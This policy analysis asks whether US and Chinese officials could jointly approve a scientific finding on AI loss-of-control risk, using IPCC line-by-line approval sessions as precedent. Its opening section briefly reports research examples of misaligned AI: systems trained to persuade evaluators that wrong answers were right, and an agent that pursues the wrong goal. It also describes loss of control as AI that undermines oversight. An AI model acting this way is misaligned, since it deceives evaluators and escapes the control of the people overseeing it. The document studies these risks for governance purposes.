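# Government-approved scientific assessments as a route to US–China recognition of AI loss-of-control risk

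## What government approval of a scientific summary is, and why it is proposed for AI

Government approval of a scientific summary is a procedure in which officials agree, sentence by sentence, on a short text about the state of research. Member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, approve the summaries of its reports this way. The question for artificial intelligence is whether American and Chinese officials could do the same with a sentence such as "current methods cannot guarantee that advanced AI stays under human control". Neither government has signed that sentence as policy, but both might agree to it as a finding, meaning a statement of what researchers know and do not know.

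As of December 2026, the United States and China have a formal dialogue on AI. According to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), it is moving forward, along with an emergency channel for incidents. The two existing international assessments are the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) and the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Neither goes to governments for line-by-line approval.

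### Misalignment and loss of control

A scientific assessment gathers and evaluates the published research on a question, then reports what is well established and what experts still dispute. It involves no new experiments. The summary for policymakers is the short text at the front, written for governments.

Researchers use two terms to describe the risk in the sample sentence. One is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it can arise. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made systems better at convincing human evaluators that an answer was right, but did not improve the answers. A system may also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and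 when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that control is hard or impossible to regain. Misalignment makes this more likely but is not enough to cause it. The system would also need two things the coin-collecting agent lacked: the ability to undermine oversight, and deployment somewhere that gave it enough access to do serious damage.

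"Loss of control" is also used more loosely. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes of losing control of "one or more AI agents" as they gain autonomy, without requiring that control be hard to regain. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where recovery would be extremely costly or impossible, and they treat today's misbehaving systems separately. Negotiators would have to choose between these meanings, and would probably argue about other terms too. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said in September 2026 that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had already settled one such term, agreeing to speak of "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence".

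Misuse is a different risk from loss of control. When a criminal uses an AI system to write malicious code, the system does what its user wants, and the problem is the user's intent. Bengio and colleagues treat malicious use as a separate category and classify loss of control as a malfunction. The two can overlap, since a person could deliberately direct a system to escape human control, but most of the concern is about systems that do so without being asked.

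Human control of weapons is easier to confuse with AI loss of control, because the two governments have already agreed on parts of how humans should control weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) reports that Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems. Two years later Xi and Trump agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both agreements concern what governments choose to hand over to machines. A government could fully comply with both and still have an AI system in a civilian data center that its operators cannot stop.

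### Four acts that are easy to confuse

If the sample sentence appears on the first page of a finished assessment, what the US and Chinese governments have each agreed to depends on what they did beforehand.

A government does not approve a report's text by nominating an expert to advise on it. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*; the published list for 2026 includes China but not the United States. These nominees gave only technical feedback, and the writers kept full discretion over the content. The UN panel has two members from China and two from the United States, all serving in a personal capacity. Its report carries a disclaimer that nothing in it represents the official position of any government. The members affirm a broad consensus but do not have to endorse every point.

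Approval is a much stronger act. As the IPCC's fact sheet defines it, governments discuss a summary for policymakers line by line until those taking part agree. The scientists who drafted the text attend to make sure that any change stays consistent with the longer underlying report. A government that has approved the sample sentence has agreed to its wording as a description of the science.

Other voting rules are possible. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggests that a council of 40 member states approve the UN panel's annual report, by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds majority if not. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording would also require a two-thirds majority. This rule would keep one or two governments from blocking a text, but it would not help if only two governments were voting,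 because a two-thirds majority would require both.

The IPCC's members accept the long report behind the summary as a "comprehensive, objective and balanced" view of the subject, without discussing it line by line. A government could therefore accept a report with the sample sentence in its fourth chapter and truthfully say that it never agreed to that sentence.

Political endorsement is a government's statement, made outside the scientific body, that it agrees with the findings or will act on them. The IPCC fact sheet uses "endorsement" differently, as the umbrella term for the IPCC's own internal steps, including approval and acceptance. Approval and political endorsement can each happen without the other. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes a case of political recognition without prior approval, the UN's scientific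 committee on atomic radiation (UNSCEAR). Governments supply UNSCEAR with data and review its drafts but do not approve them, and the General Assembly later passes resolutions acknowledging the reports. Under the route being discussed for AI, governments would approve the summary first, and a political declaration might follow later or not at all.

### The argument for approval

Proposals to give AI something like the IPCC date back to at least October 2023, when *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out design principles for a new body that would assess and validate the evidence on AI safety. Its signatories included the AI executives Mustafa Suleyman and Dario Amodei. Pouget and colleagues recommended that the UN have scientists and government policymakers write its AI reports together, much as the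 IPCC does, arguing that scientific rigor alone does not win political acceptance.

These plans were for global bodies. The case for a finding approved by the US and Chinese governments uses the same reasoning and rests on four premises. Each is a claim about how governments behave or about the state of the research, so it can be tested against past cases and current evidence.

The first is that a government gives up less by approving a finding than by making a commitment. The sample sentence does not limit anyone's training runs or call for inspections. This matters because formal agreement has been hard to reach. The September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), although US officials had announced plans for an incident line. In November, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi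 calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the two leaders took opposing positions on regulation. A president who rejects global regulation could, in principle, still let his scientists and diplomats agree on what the research shows.

Officials may not see approval as such a small concession. Geden (2025) cites social scientists who describe the IPCC's practices as "de facto governance" because its texts help to legitimize some courses of action, even though the panel is neutral on policy in principle. A diplomat who expects others to cite an approved sentence when they later argue for regulation will negotiate over it as if it were regulation.

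The second premise is that officials who have negotiated a sentence find it hard to disown. When the UN panel's report came out in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). But a government can know of a report and still reject it, especially one with a disclaimer that it speaks for no government. A delegation that argued over the wording and then let it pass has given up that option. Pouget and colleagues also observe that participants in such a process reappear in other international forums and in policymaking at home, and Geden also sees part of the IPCC's value in the discussions themselves.

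This premise is in tension with the first. A finding is easy to approve because it doesn't oblige anyone to act, which may also make it easy to ignore. The route works only if governments find it easy to approve a finding but hard to repudiate it later, perhaps under a different administration whose officials took no part in the approval.

Third, a shared finding is supposed to give later talks a common starting point. Pouget and colleagues call shared scientific understanding a precondition for the progress made on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, though they concede that it does not guarantee cooperation. It is less obvious that governments have to approve the finding. Governments did not approve the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, yet the UN's page for the report calls it a "common scientific starting point" for the July 2026 Global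 Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva.

Government approval would help most on topics where one side might otherwise reopen the question of whether a problem exists, and loss of control looks like such a topic. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects US–China measures to begin with risks that both sides already recognize, such as cybersecurity and the misuse of biology, and lists loss of control only as a possible addition. Some analysts would rather have no negotiated text. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the talks to stay a modest exchange of technical best practices with no bargaining, whereas line-by-line approval requires governments to bargain over the wording.

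The last premise is that the science is firm enough to state, which depends on the statement. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues report that some find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. A sentence that gave a probability would be caught in that dispute. The sample sentence avoids it by describing only methods, on which the two assessments are close. Bengio and colleagues call alignment an open scientific problem. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI comes closest to the sample wording, saying that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems "are lacking" and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions. Someone who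 thinks catastrophe is implausible could sign either statement.

That caution makes the sentence weak. Engineers can rarely guarantee anything outright, so a skeptical official could agree that AI comes with no guarantee and draw no conclusion from it. A government would learn more from a finding on how far current methods fall short and for which systems, but there is less agreement on those points. The sentence also goes out of date quickly. Pouget and colleagues put the IPCC's usual cycle at five to seven years. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, a five-year cycle would span eight doublings. A single bilateral finding would take far less time to produce than a full climate assessment, but it would need revising far more often.

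Pouget and colleagues recommended government approval for a broad UN report on AI's risks and benefits. Their plan would leave loss of control mainly to a separate annual report, not subject to government approval, on the risks of the most advanced systems. Independent scientists would have editorial control of that report, with little input from policymakers, because forecasts and scenarios are easy to politicize when governments help draft them. Pouget and colleagues noted that critics accuse the IPCC of having made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise.

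## How the IPCC approves a summary line by line

Whether compromise weakens the IPCC's summaries depends on who can change the text, when, and by what rule. The IPCC (2013) sets out the procedure in Appendix A to its governing principles. For most of the process, governments nominate experts and send comments, and scientists decide which experts to select and how to respond to the comments. Officials and scientists have to agree on each sentence of the summary only in the final week.

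### From outline to final draft

An assessment begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments, observer organizations and the panel's elected officers (the bureau) nominate the participants, and the bureau chooses among them. The member governments then agree on the outline and decide whether to go ahead. A government can try to keep a subject out of the assessment at this stage. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes 2024), which draws on interviews and observation of the sessions, describes how large emitters resisted chapter headings in one report that would have opened the division between developed and developing countries to analysis. The dispute resumed in 2014, when governments met to approve that report's summary.

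Governments and observers also nominate the authors. The IPCC has three working groups, which cover physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation. The bureau of the relevant group picks the authors, aiming for a range of scientific views and a mix of regions. Expert reviewers get the first draft of the chapters, normally for eight weeks. Experts and governments then review a revised draft together for at least eight weeks, and each government sends one combined set of comments. Authors must respond to every comment, according to *Peer Review* (2022). The panel publishes the drafts, comments and replies once the report is finished, so outsiders can see which objections the authors rejected.

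The working group's co-chairs draft the summary alongside the chapters, usually with two authors from each chapter. Governments comment on it in writing twice. According to Hughes, the drafting team has about two weeks to revise after the last comments arrive, and governments often see the result only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens. The co-chairs time the release carefully, because an early release gives delegations time to build strong positions, while a late one means they start the session with a grievance.

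### Inside the approval session

The session usually lasts about five days. Delegations sit in alphabetical order, facing the co-chairs and the current section's authors on a podium. A screen shows the text, with the current passage highlighted in yellow. The authors explain it and point to the evidence in the chapters. Delegates raise their country flags to speak, often to ask what a term means, and the chair presses them for concrete wording. When someone offers a change, the authors say whether it fits the chapter. If a delegate wanted to insert "some" before "current methods" in the sample sentence about AI, the authors would have to say whether the chapters had found any method that does give a guarantee.

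If the discussion stalls, the chair sends the passage to a contact group, usually with co-chairs from a developed and a developing country, or to a smaller "huddle", sometimes in a corridor. The objecting delegates then work on the wording with the authors, which can take minutes or days. Hughes describes authors stepping outside to redraft, going back to the literature or contacting colleagues from the chapter team, while delegates send photos of the new wording home or phone a minister. The new text then returns to the plenary, where any delegation can still object. If none does, the chair brings down the gavel to approve the sentence.

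Appendix A uses "approval" only for this "detailed, line by line discussion and agreement". Adoption, "a process of endorsement section by section (and not line by line)", falls between approval and the acceptance of a long report as a whole. The panel uses adoption for the longer part of its synthesis reports, roughly a page at a time. The cover of an accepted report must state that the working group did not approve it in detail. After a working group approves a summary, the full panel must formally accept it but cannot change it.

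Line-by-line approval does not formally require unanimity. In its general principles, the IPCC (2013) tells delegates to use "all best endeavours to reach consensus". If delegates judge consensus impossible, governments with differing views explain them and can ask to have them recorded. Scientific disagreements go into the document itself, and disagreements about policy or procedure go into the session report. Separately, IPCC guidance reproduced by ENSSER (2025), a European scientists' network, requires authors to record views that are scientifically valid but cannot be reconciled with the consensus.

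In practice, chairs work hard to avoid footnotes recording dissent, and a government that would be the only one dissenting has a reason to give way. Such footnotes would do little for a text between two governments. If China used one to dissent from a finding that the United States supported, the finding would represent only the American view.

### How a summary expresses certainty

Delegates often argue about how certain a finding should sound, so the IPCC gives its authors fixed terms for expressing certainty. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the terms used in the 2013 and 2014 reports. Authors rate the evidence behind a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to judge their confidence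 in the finding as very low, low, medium, high or very high.

Confidence rises with both evidence and agreement, but no formula converts those two ratings into a confidence level. The same pair of ratings can lead to different levels, and authors have to give a "traceable account" of their judgment in the chapter. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only the two ratings. Authors use a second set of terms when they can estimate the probability of an outcome, which confidence does not measure.

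| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use three terms from the previous assessment: "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", and their boundaries are deliberately fuzzy. Under the guidance, authors may not use "about as likely as not", which states a probability, to mean that nobody knows.

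Changing a single adverb can therefore change a finding's stated probability. Hughes recounts that at the 2007 session on physical science, China and Saudi Arabia wanted to weaken the finding that human greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the observed warming. They proposed deleting "very" or writing "increasingly very likely". Deleting "very" would have lowered the minimum probability on the scale above from 90% to 66%. The published summary kept "very likely".

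This vocabulary would suit a finding on loss of control better than a single probability. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to assign a confidence level where the underlying processes are poorly known, and to rate a conditional finding separately from its condition. Authors could rate the evidence that AI systems will become able to undermine oversight separately from the evidence about what would follow if they did. Two governments could then approve the finding about consequences even if they disagreed about whether AI systems will gain that ability.

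### Madrid, 1995

The IPCC did not have this scale when it approved its best-known sentence in Madrid in 1995. The earliest guidance on uncertainty that Mastrandrea and colleagues cite dates from 2000, so the delegates were arguing over ordinary English words. They met from 27 to 29 November to accept the 11 chapters of the physical science report and approve its summary. Houghton, who co-chaired the session, wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that 177 delegates from 96 countries attended, along with 28 scientists and 14 representatives of non-governmental organizations. The most active industry group was the Global Climate Coalition, an energy lobby that worked closely with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations.

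Most of the trouble concerned Chapter 8, on whether scientists could already detect human influence in the climate record. *The 1995 IPCC Report* (Edwards and Schneider 1997) explains that earlier models, driven only by carbon dioxide, had predicted about twice the warming that thermometers showed and had put too much of it in the northern hemisphere. When researchers added sulfate pollution, which cools the regions beneath it, the predicted pattern came much closer to observations, and the match improved over time.

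Several oil-exporting and developing countries objected to the chapter's conclusions, and the Kenyan delegate moved to drop it. The chair sent the matter to a drafting group, where delegates spent most of a day with about half a dozen of the chapter's authors. Schneider, one of the scientists there, sat next to the Kenyan delegate, who had scientific training and was gradually persuaded. Saudi Arabia sent nobody to the group. When it objected again in plenary, Santer, the chapter's lead author, asked why no Saudi had come, and the head of the Saudi delegation replied that his delegation was small. The Kenyan delegate, his country's only representative, said that he had managed to attend and now had no objections. According to Edwards and Schneider, this stopped a growing movement against the chapter.

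Most of the remaining argument was over two sentences in the summary. One began "More convincing evidence" and described studies that compared patterns of warming with model results. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted it to begin "Some preliminary evidence" because the draft chapter had used the word "preliminary". After an hour and a half, the meeting settled on "More convincing recent evidence", with a footnote recording the two countries' dissent. They later asked for the footnote to be removed.

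The other sentence read, in draft, "The balance of evidence suggests human influence on global climate." Saudi Arabia thought "balance of evidence" far too strong. Delegates tried "weight" and "preponderance" instead of "balance", "points to" and "indicates" instead of "suggests", and "appreciable", "detectable" and "measurable" before "human influence". Very late in the discussion, the British delegate suggested "discernible" instead of "appreciable", and the room applauded. The final summary said that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". "Discernible" means that scientists can make out a human effect, but doesn't specify how large it is. The rest of that paragraph in the summary, about three-quarters of it, consists of caveats.

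Houghton recalled that the meeting made no unsatisfactory compromises and that the final text was clearer and more accurate than the draft. Trenberth, a lead author, was much angrier in his account from the time, *Some impressions of the IPCC Working Group I 1995 Final (Fifth) Plenary*. The interpreters left at about 8 p.m. on the last day, a third of the delegates left soon after, and by the end only about 30% of the countries remained. He complained that even a majority of 93 to 2 was not enough to settle the wording, and that in the last few hours all of the wording was Saudi. The US delegation also recorded its disappointment.

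Both men had a stake in the outcome, since one had run the meeting and the other had lost arguments in it. They were also looking at different parts of the text. The attribution sentence held up well during approval, but one of Trenberth's examples is hard to dismiss. He had suggested the heading "Anthropogenic aerosols tend to mask global warming". The approved version, "Anthropogenic aerosols tend to produce negative radiative forcings", is true, but few ministers would understand it.

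#### The dispute over Chapter 8

After Madrid, Santer revised Chapter 8 and removed its "Concluding Summary". In *The IPCC* (1996), the Global Climate Coalition accused the panel of cleansing the chapter of doubt after governments had accepted it. The deletions it listed included a statement that no study had yet positively attributed any of the observed change to human causes. In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, repeated the charge in the *Wall Street Journal* and called the changes a corruption of peer review. He had not attended the meetings or contacted Santer.

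The coalition said that both the working group and the full panel had accepted the chapter before the changes. It was right about the working group, which had accepted the chapter in Madrid. But according to Edwards and Schneider, Santer made the changes in early December, and the full panel accepted the revised chapter in Rome later that month. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers environmental talks, dates the Rome session to 11–15 December.

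Santer and his colleagues replied that the rules obliged them to respond to comments, including those made in Madrid. Houghton had authorized the changes, and the US government had asked in its review that the authors modify the text after the meeting. No member government backed the accusation. Edwards and Schneider side with Santer, and Schneider had co-signed his reply, which gives some weight to their concession that the rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes after acceptance and never specified when a chapter became final. They also cite a *Nature* editorial that judged the coalition's analysis generally false but acknowledged that the changes may have subtly favored the report's conclusions.

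Under the current Appendix A, apart from grammar and minor editing, authors may change a chapter after acceptance only to make it consistent with the summary, and they must list the changes in writing. A critic can still object that scientists are editing their chapters to fit a text that governments negotiated. Any joint US–China assessment would need a rule on when chapters become final, agreed before anyone had a reason to exploit its absence.

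### What changes between the draft and the approved text

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares the drafts that governments received for comment with the final texts of all eight summaries from the Fourth and Fifth Assessment Reports. This comparison can show what usually happens, which participants' accounts of single sessions cannot. Every summary grew, by 17% to 53%, excluding figures and tables. The average length of the Fifth Assessment Report's summaries rose from 8,309 words to 10,518.

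For one of the eight, the 2014 summary on impacts and adaptation, they also classified each of the 886 revisions by purpose. The summary's authors made 598 of them before the plenary, in response to written comments, and the other 288 came out of the plenary. The earlier changes mostly improved clarity, scientific rigor and explanation. In the plenary, policy relevance accounted for 15% of the purposes, up from 6% before it, and adding examples and concepts accounted for another 15%. Only about 6% of the plenary purposes concerned how heavily to qualify a statement. Some of the softening that critics worry about would fall into this category, but the count does not separate changes that weakened a statement from those that strengthened it.

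Politically sensitive passages usually got longer too. In the 2013 summary on physical science, the findings on observed temperature rise grew from 132 words to 217, and those on the apparent slowdown in warming from 54 to 128. Large cuts happened where governments failed to agree. In the 2014 summary on mitigation, a section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. In two unusually tense sessions, that summary lost 33 words for every 100 added, and the 2007 summary on impacts lost 47. The other six summaries lost between 7 and 17.

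Mach and colleagues took part in the IPCC process and chose to study the impacts summary closely because they knew it best, so they may have judged the purpose of revisions generously. A word count also doesn't show whether a longer passage has lost its main point. Even so, their figures make it hard to argue that governments routinely strip the text of substance, since IPCC authors do most of the rewriting themselves before the session.

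### How delegations use the session

Governments do not have equal influence over the summary. Hughes found that about 30 of the 100 or so that attend take an active part. In the records of the three working-group sessions of the Sixth Assessment Report, the European Union and its members made 24% of the interventions, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%. China ranked eighth with 3%. Most countries send a single delegate, who cannot follow a contact group and the plenary at the same time. A government also needs specialists at home who have read the chapters, because an objection works best when it cites the report itself or the rules of procedure.

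Delegations that want to slow or weaken a text can object repeatedly, reopen passages the plenary has already approved, or skip a huddle and then reject its result on the grounds that they were absent. They can also add a qualifier each time a term appears. In the 2022 session on mitigation, Saudi Arabia asked seven times to add "unabated" to sentences about reducing emissions, which would limit those sentences to emissions that nobody captures. Time pressure helps delegations that are willing to wait. The 2023 session in Interlaken ran two days over, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023), and delegates from poorer countries had to leave before the end. Two governments meeting alone would not have the problem of other delegations leaving early, but either could still stall until time ran out.

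The clearest case of deletion comes from the 2014 session on mitigation. The draft contained figures showing emissions for countries grouped by income. Some developing countries with fast-growing emissions wanted to keep the older division between developed and developing countries, under which developed countries had taken on the binding targets. They said openly that they feared policymakers would use the summary in the talks on a new climate agreement. A contact group met over three days but failed to agree, so the plenary cut all the disputed figures and paragraphs. Hughes counts four deleted figures, while Mach and colleagues count three. Some of the authors then published the deleted figures in *Science*.

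Governments removed these figures because they assigned responsibility for emissions to particular groups of countries while those countries were negotiating over who should cut. No one had shown the figures to be wrong. A finding about whether methods of controlling AI work would not single out countries in this way. But governments would probably remove one that compared the safety of American and Chinese systems, or identified whose companies were moving too fast.

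### Does approval water down the science?

Critics can point to that deletion and to smaller losses. In Interlaken, Finland proposed a line naming fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected, and the line stayed out, according to a journalist quoted in EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. China opposed stating in a footnote how far emissions had to fall by 2035, but accepted the same figures in a table. The critics say a process that needs every active government's consent will drift toward what the most reluctant one can accept.

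The IPCC argues that governments cannot get a claim into the text unless the science supports it. The Quaker United Nations Office, an observer at the 2023 session, writes in *IPCC 58th Session* that the panel may refuse suggestions that challenge the integrity of the science. The IPCC (2010) even lists word-by-word approval as one of four safeguards that keep the text faithful to the research, because it leaves little room for one or a few individuals to shape the message. Authors do have power during approval. In the argument over Chapter 8, the Saudi delegate told Santer that his job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion", but the finding was still approved.

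Authors can block an unsupported sentence, but they cannot keep a supported one in the text if a government refuses to approve it. Hughes notes that their authority does not always prevent sentences from becoming vaguer or disappearing. Readers can therefore put considerable trust in what an approved summary contains, but they cannot infer anything from what it omits. The main danger for a finding on loss of control would be that it is left out or made too general to be informative, even if it remains accurate.

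The IPCC's wording on human-caused warming has grown stronger even though governments must approve it. Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused warming* (2021) traces the change across the assessments. In 1990 the IPCC thought it unlikely that the enhanced greenhouse effect would be unequivocally detected for a decade or more. The Madrid sentence followed five years later, and in 2021 the summary used the word "unequivocal". Governments with large oil revenues approved each step. However, the change took 31 years, and the evidence had become overwhelming by the end.

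The other half of the defense is that governments come to regard a text they have argued over as their own, and Mach and colleagues credit approval with giving the summaries more influence than the reports behind them. Some evidence for this comes from July 1996, months after the Madrid session, when the US official Tim Wirth quoted the new assessment at length in announcing that Washington would now support a binding emissions target, having previously accepted only voluntary ones. Edwards and Schneider caution that nobody can know how much the report influenced the decision. It is also impossible to tell whether the same chapters would have been as useful to Wirth if governments had not argued over the summary in Madrid. Governments can also stop supporting jointly approved science, as Washington did when it declined to welcome the 2018 report on 1.5°C and has done again since 2025.

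## The 2018 report on 1.5°C: approved in October, not welcomed in December

The IPCC wrote its 2018 report at the request of governments, made through the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty under which they negotiate over emissions. Negotiators had long treated 2°C of warming above pre-industrial levels as the limit, and Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* dates the formal adoption of that limit to the 2010 conference in Cancun. Small island states wanted a lower one. At the Paris conference in 2015, governments agreed to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C as well, although researchers knew little about how much harm this would avoid or how anyone could achieve it. The conference therefore invited the IPCC to report on both questions in 2018.

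### The approval in Songdo

Delegates from more than 130 countries met in Songdo, South Korea, from 1 to 6 October 2018 to approve the summary. The United States had already submitted nine pages of confidential comments. In them, it raised doubts about the science and warned that the report could hold back economic development, according to Climate Home News' *Leaked US critique of climate report sets stage for political showdown*. The authors revised the June draft in response to more than 3,600 government comments, but delegations got the new version only the evening before the session. Saudi Arabia, India and several other countries complained that they had prepared for the June draft.

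In the first dispute, the United States and China were on the same side. Saudi Arabia wanted a general statement about what researchers did and did not know about 1.5°C, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018) lists the United States, China and Belgium as supporters. The European Union called such a caveat unusual, and Saint Lucia pointed out that the authors had surveyed 6,000 studies. Co-chair Jim Skea proposed a sentence saying that the summary identifies knowledge gaps section by section, and delegates accepted it. This matters to anyone who later cites the text, because a general warning on the first page would weaken every finding, while a gap noted under costs weakens only the findings on costs.

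The main dispute over equity was between China and the United States. *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting* (Bose and Raman, 2018), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group sympathetic to developing countries, gives the fullest account. The draft said that international cooperation "can support" climate action in developing countries. China led a group that wanted stronger wording and a reference to the "principle of equity and fairness". The US delegates replied that they would accept only what was in the underlying report. Egypt then showed them where the words appeared in it. The Americans still refused, now arguing that governments in the UNFCCC talks would present the principle as backed by science.

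After more than seven hours, the two sides settled on "taking into account equity as well as effectiveness". They described international cooperation as "a critical enabler", close to what China had asked for, and left out the word "principle". The United States and China can evidently agree on the wording of a scientific sentence. But the American objection began as a complaint about evidence and turned out to be about how others would use the sentence. Negotiators working on loss of control should expect similar objections.

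The authors made limited concessions in two other disputes. India and other developing countries objected that the draft gave only the remaining carbon budget, meaning how much carbon dioxide the world could still emit, and left out what countries had already emitted. The authors added an estimate that past emissions had used up about 2,200 billion tonnes of the budget for 1.5°C. They would not give the total budget, and a footnote explains that the report did not assess it. Delegates also questioned findings that relied on a single study. The authors mostly defended their confidence ratings but lowered one from high to medium because only one paper supported the finding.

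The hardest argument was about national climate pledges. The draft said that the pledges governments had made under the Paris Agreement would not limit warming to 1.5°C. Saudi Arabia wanted to delete the references to the pledges and the agreement, arguing that governments had decided in 2016 to keep pledges out of the report. The dispute over mentioning the Paris Agreement lasted through Friday night and into Saturday. The co-chairs finally invoked the procedure for cases without consensus, which delegates had to look up. A participant told NDTV that Saudi Arabia stopped blocking a passage on cutting fossil fuels when the meeting was about to record the Saudi objection in a footnote. Saudi Arabia and Egypt had their reservations recorded in the session report instead.

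The finding on pledges barely changed. Saudi Arabia obtained a note in the minutes and a change of wording, from the formal name for the pledges to "nationally stated mitigation ambitions". The approved text kept the draft's projected emissions for 2030 and its conclusion that they are too high.

### What the United States said it had agreed to

The summary passed on Saturday afternoon, 22 hours late according to *New IPCC report on global warming of 1.5°C adopted* (Bose, 2018). When the IPCC's chair, Hoesung Lee, asked the full panel to accept the result, the United States stated what its agreement meant.

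*Trump admin shrugs off warnings in U.N. climate report* (Northey, 2018) quotes the State Department's written statement. The department thanked the scientists, then noted that governments had not discussed the chapters line by line and that the authors remained responsible for them. It concluded that acceptance of the report "does not imply endorsement by the United States of the specific findings". This accurately describes what acceptance means at the IPCC.

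In the meeting, the US delegate went further and said, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, that approving the summary did not imply endorsement of all its key messages either. Bose reports the reasoning that the summary drew on chapters governments had not negotiated. This argument is much weaker, because the Americans had spent a week on the summary's wording and had won changes to it, including the word "effectiveness". Lee said that the statement would go into the session report, and the panel accepted the summary without changing it.

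The United States had broken no rule. Scientific American noted that the session was not meant to make officials endorse the scientists' work, and the US Environmental Protection Agency said that week that governments "do not formally endorse specific findings". But a government that has agreed that a summary accurately reflects the research can still be asked whether it believes the research. *State Dept casts doubt on UN climate report* (Ebbs and Finnegan, 2018) reports that journalists asked a State Department spokesman this several times, and that he talked about America's falling emissions instead. President Trump said of the report that he wanted to look at "who drew it".

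China's first official response was more favorable. Li Gao, who headed the government's climate change department, said the findings showed how urgent action was, according to Climate Cooperation China's *MEE*. He also called for more research on costs, one of the gaps Saudi Arabia had raised in Songdo. He added no disclaimer about what China's approval had meant.

### "Welcome" or "note" in Katowice

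Two months later, at the UNFCCC's annual conference in Katowice, Poland, the convention's technical advisory body had to agree on a sentence acknowledging the report, and delegates argued over the verb. In UN texts, "note" and "take note of" have roughly the same neutral meaning, that the meeting has received a document and expresses no view of it. "Welcome" creates no legal duty, but it means that the governments present were glad to have the document and, depending on what follows the verb, that they approve of its contents.

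The decision that the Katowice conference eventually adopted uses both verbs. In the text printed in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-fourth session* (2019), governments welcomed "with appreciation" an assessment of climate finance, "in particular its key findings and recommendations", but only took note of the outcome of a year-long dialogue about their collective efforts. Small island states wanted the conference to welcome the IPCC report.

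The draft before the technical body said to "take note" of the report. Climate Action Network's *IPCC SR1.5* (2018), a newsletter from a coalition of environmental groups, attributes this wording to objections from Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, the United States and Russia. On 8 December the Maldives, speaking for the small island states, asked to "welcome" the report instead. The European Union, Norway, Canada, South Africa, the least developed countries and many others supported the change. A delegate from Saint Kitts and Nevis estimated that more than 100 countries supported it.

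Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed the change. The United States said it could accept the draft as it stood and repeated its October disclaimer. The transcript in REDD-Monitor's *A storm in a Katowice tea cup* (2018) shows that the disclaimer again covered both acceptance of the report and approval of the summary. The State Department told CNN (2018) that it would not welcome the report "as that would denote endorsement". Both sides therefore took "welcome" to mean endorsement, which is why neither would give way on the word.

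Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 8 December 2018* (2018) does not name China among either the supporters or the opponents. China's delegation did speak at the same meeting, voicing "serious concerns" about a text on indigenous peoples. Staying silent on the report let China avoid a quarrel with either the small islands or the oil exporters. The episode therefore provides no evidence that China would defend an approved finding when another power disowns it.

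After a huddle, someone proposed a compromise in which the technical body would "welcome the effort of the IPCC experts". Many countries refused because the wording praised the experts but did not mention their work. The chair then applied a rule that carries unfinished items over to the next session, so the body did not agree on any sentence about the report, including the one that noted it.

#### Why one verb mattered

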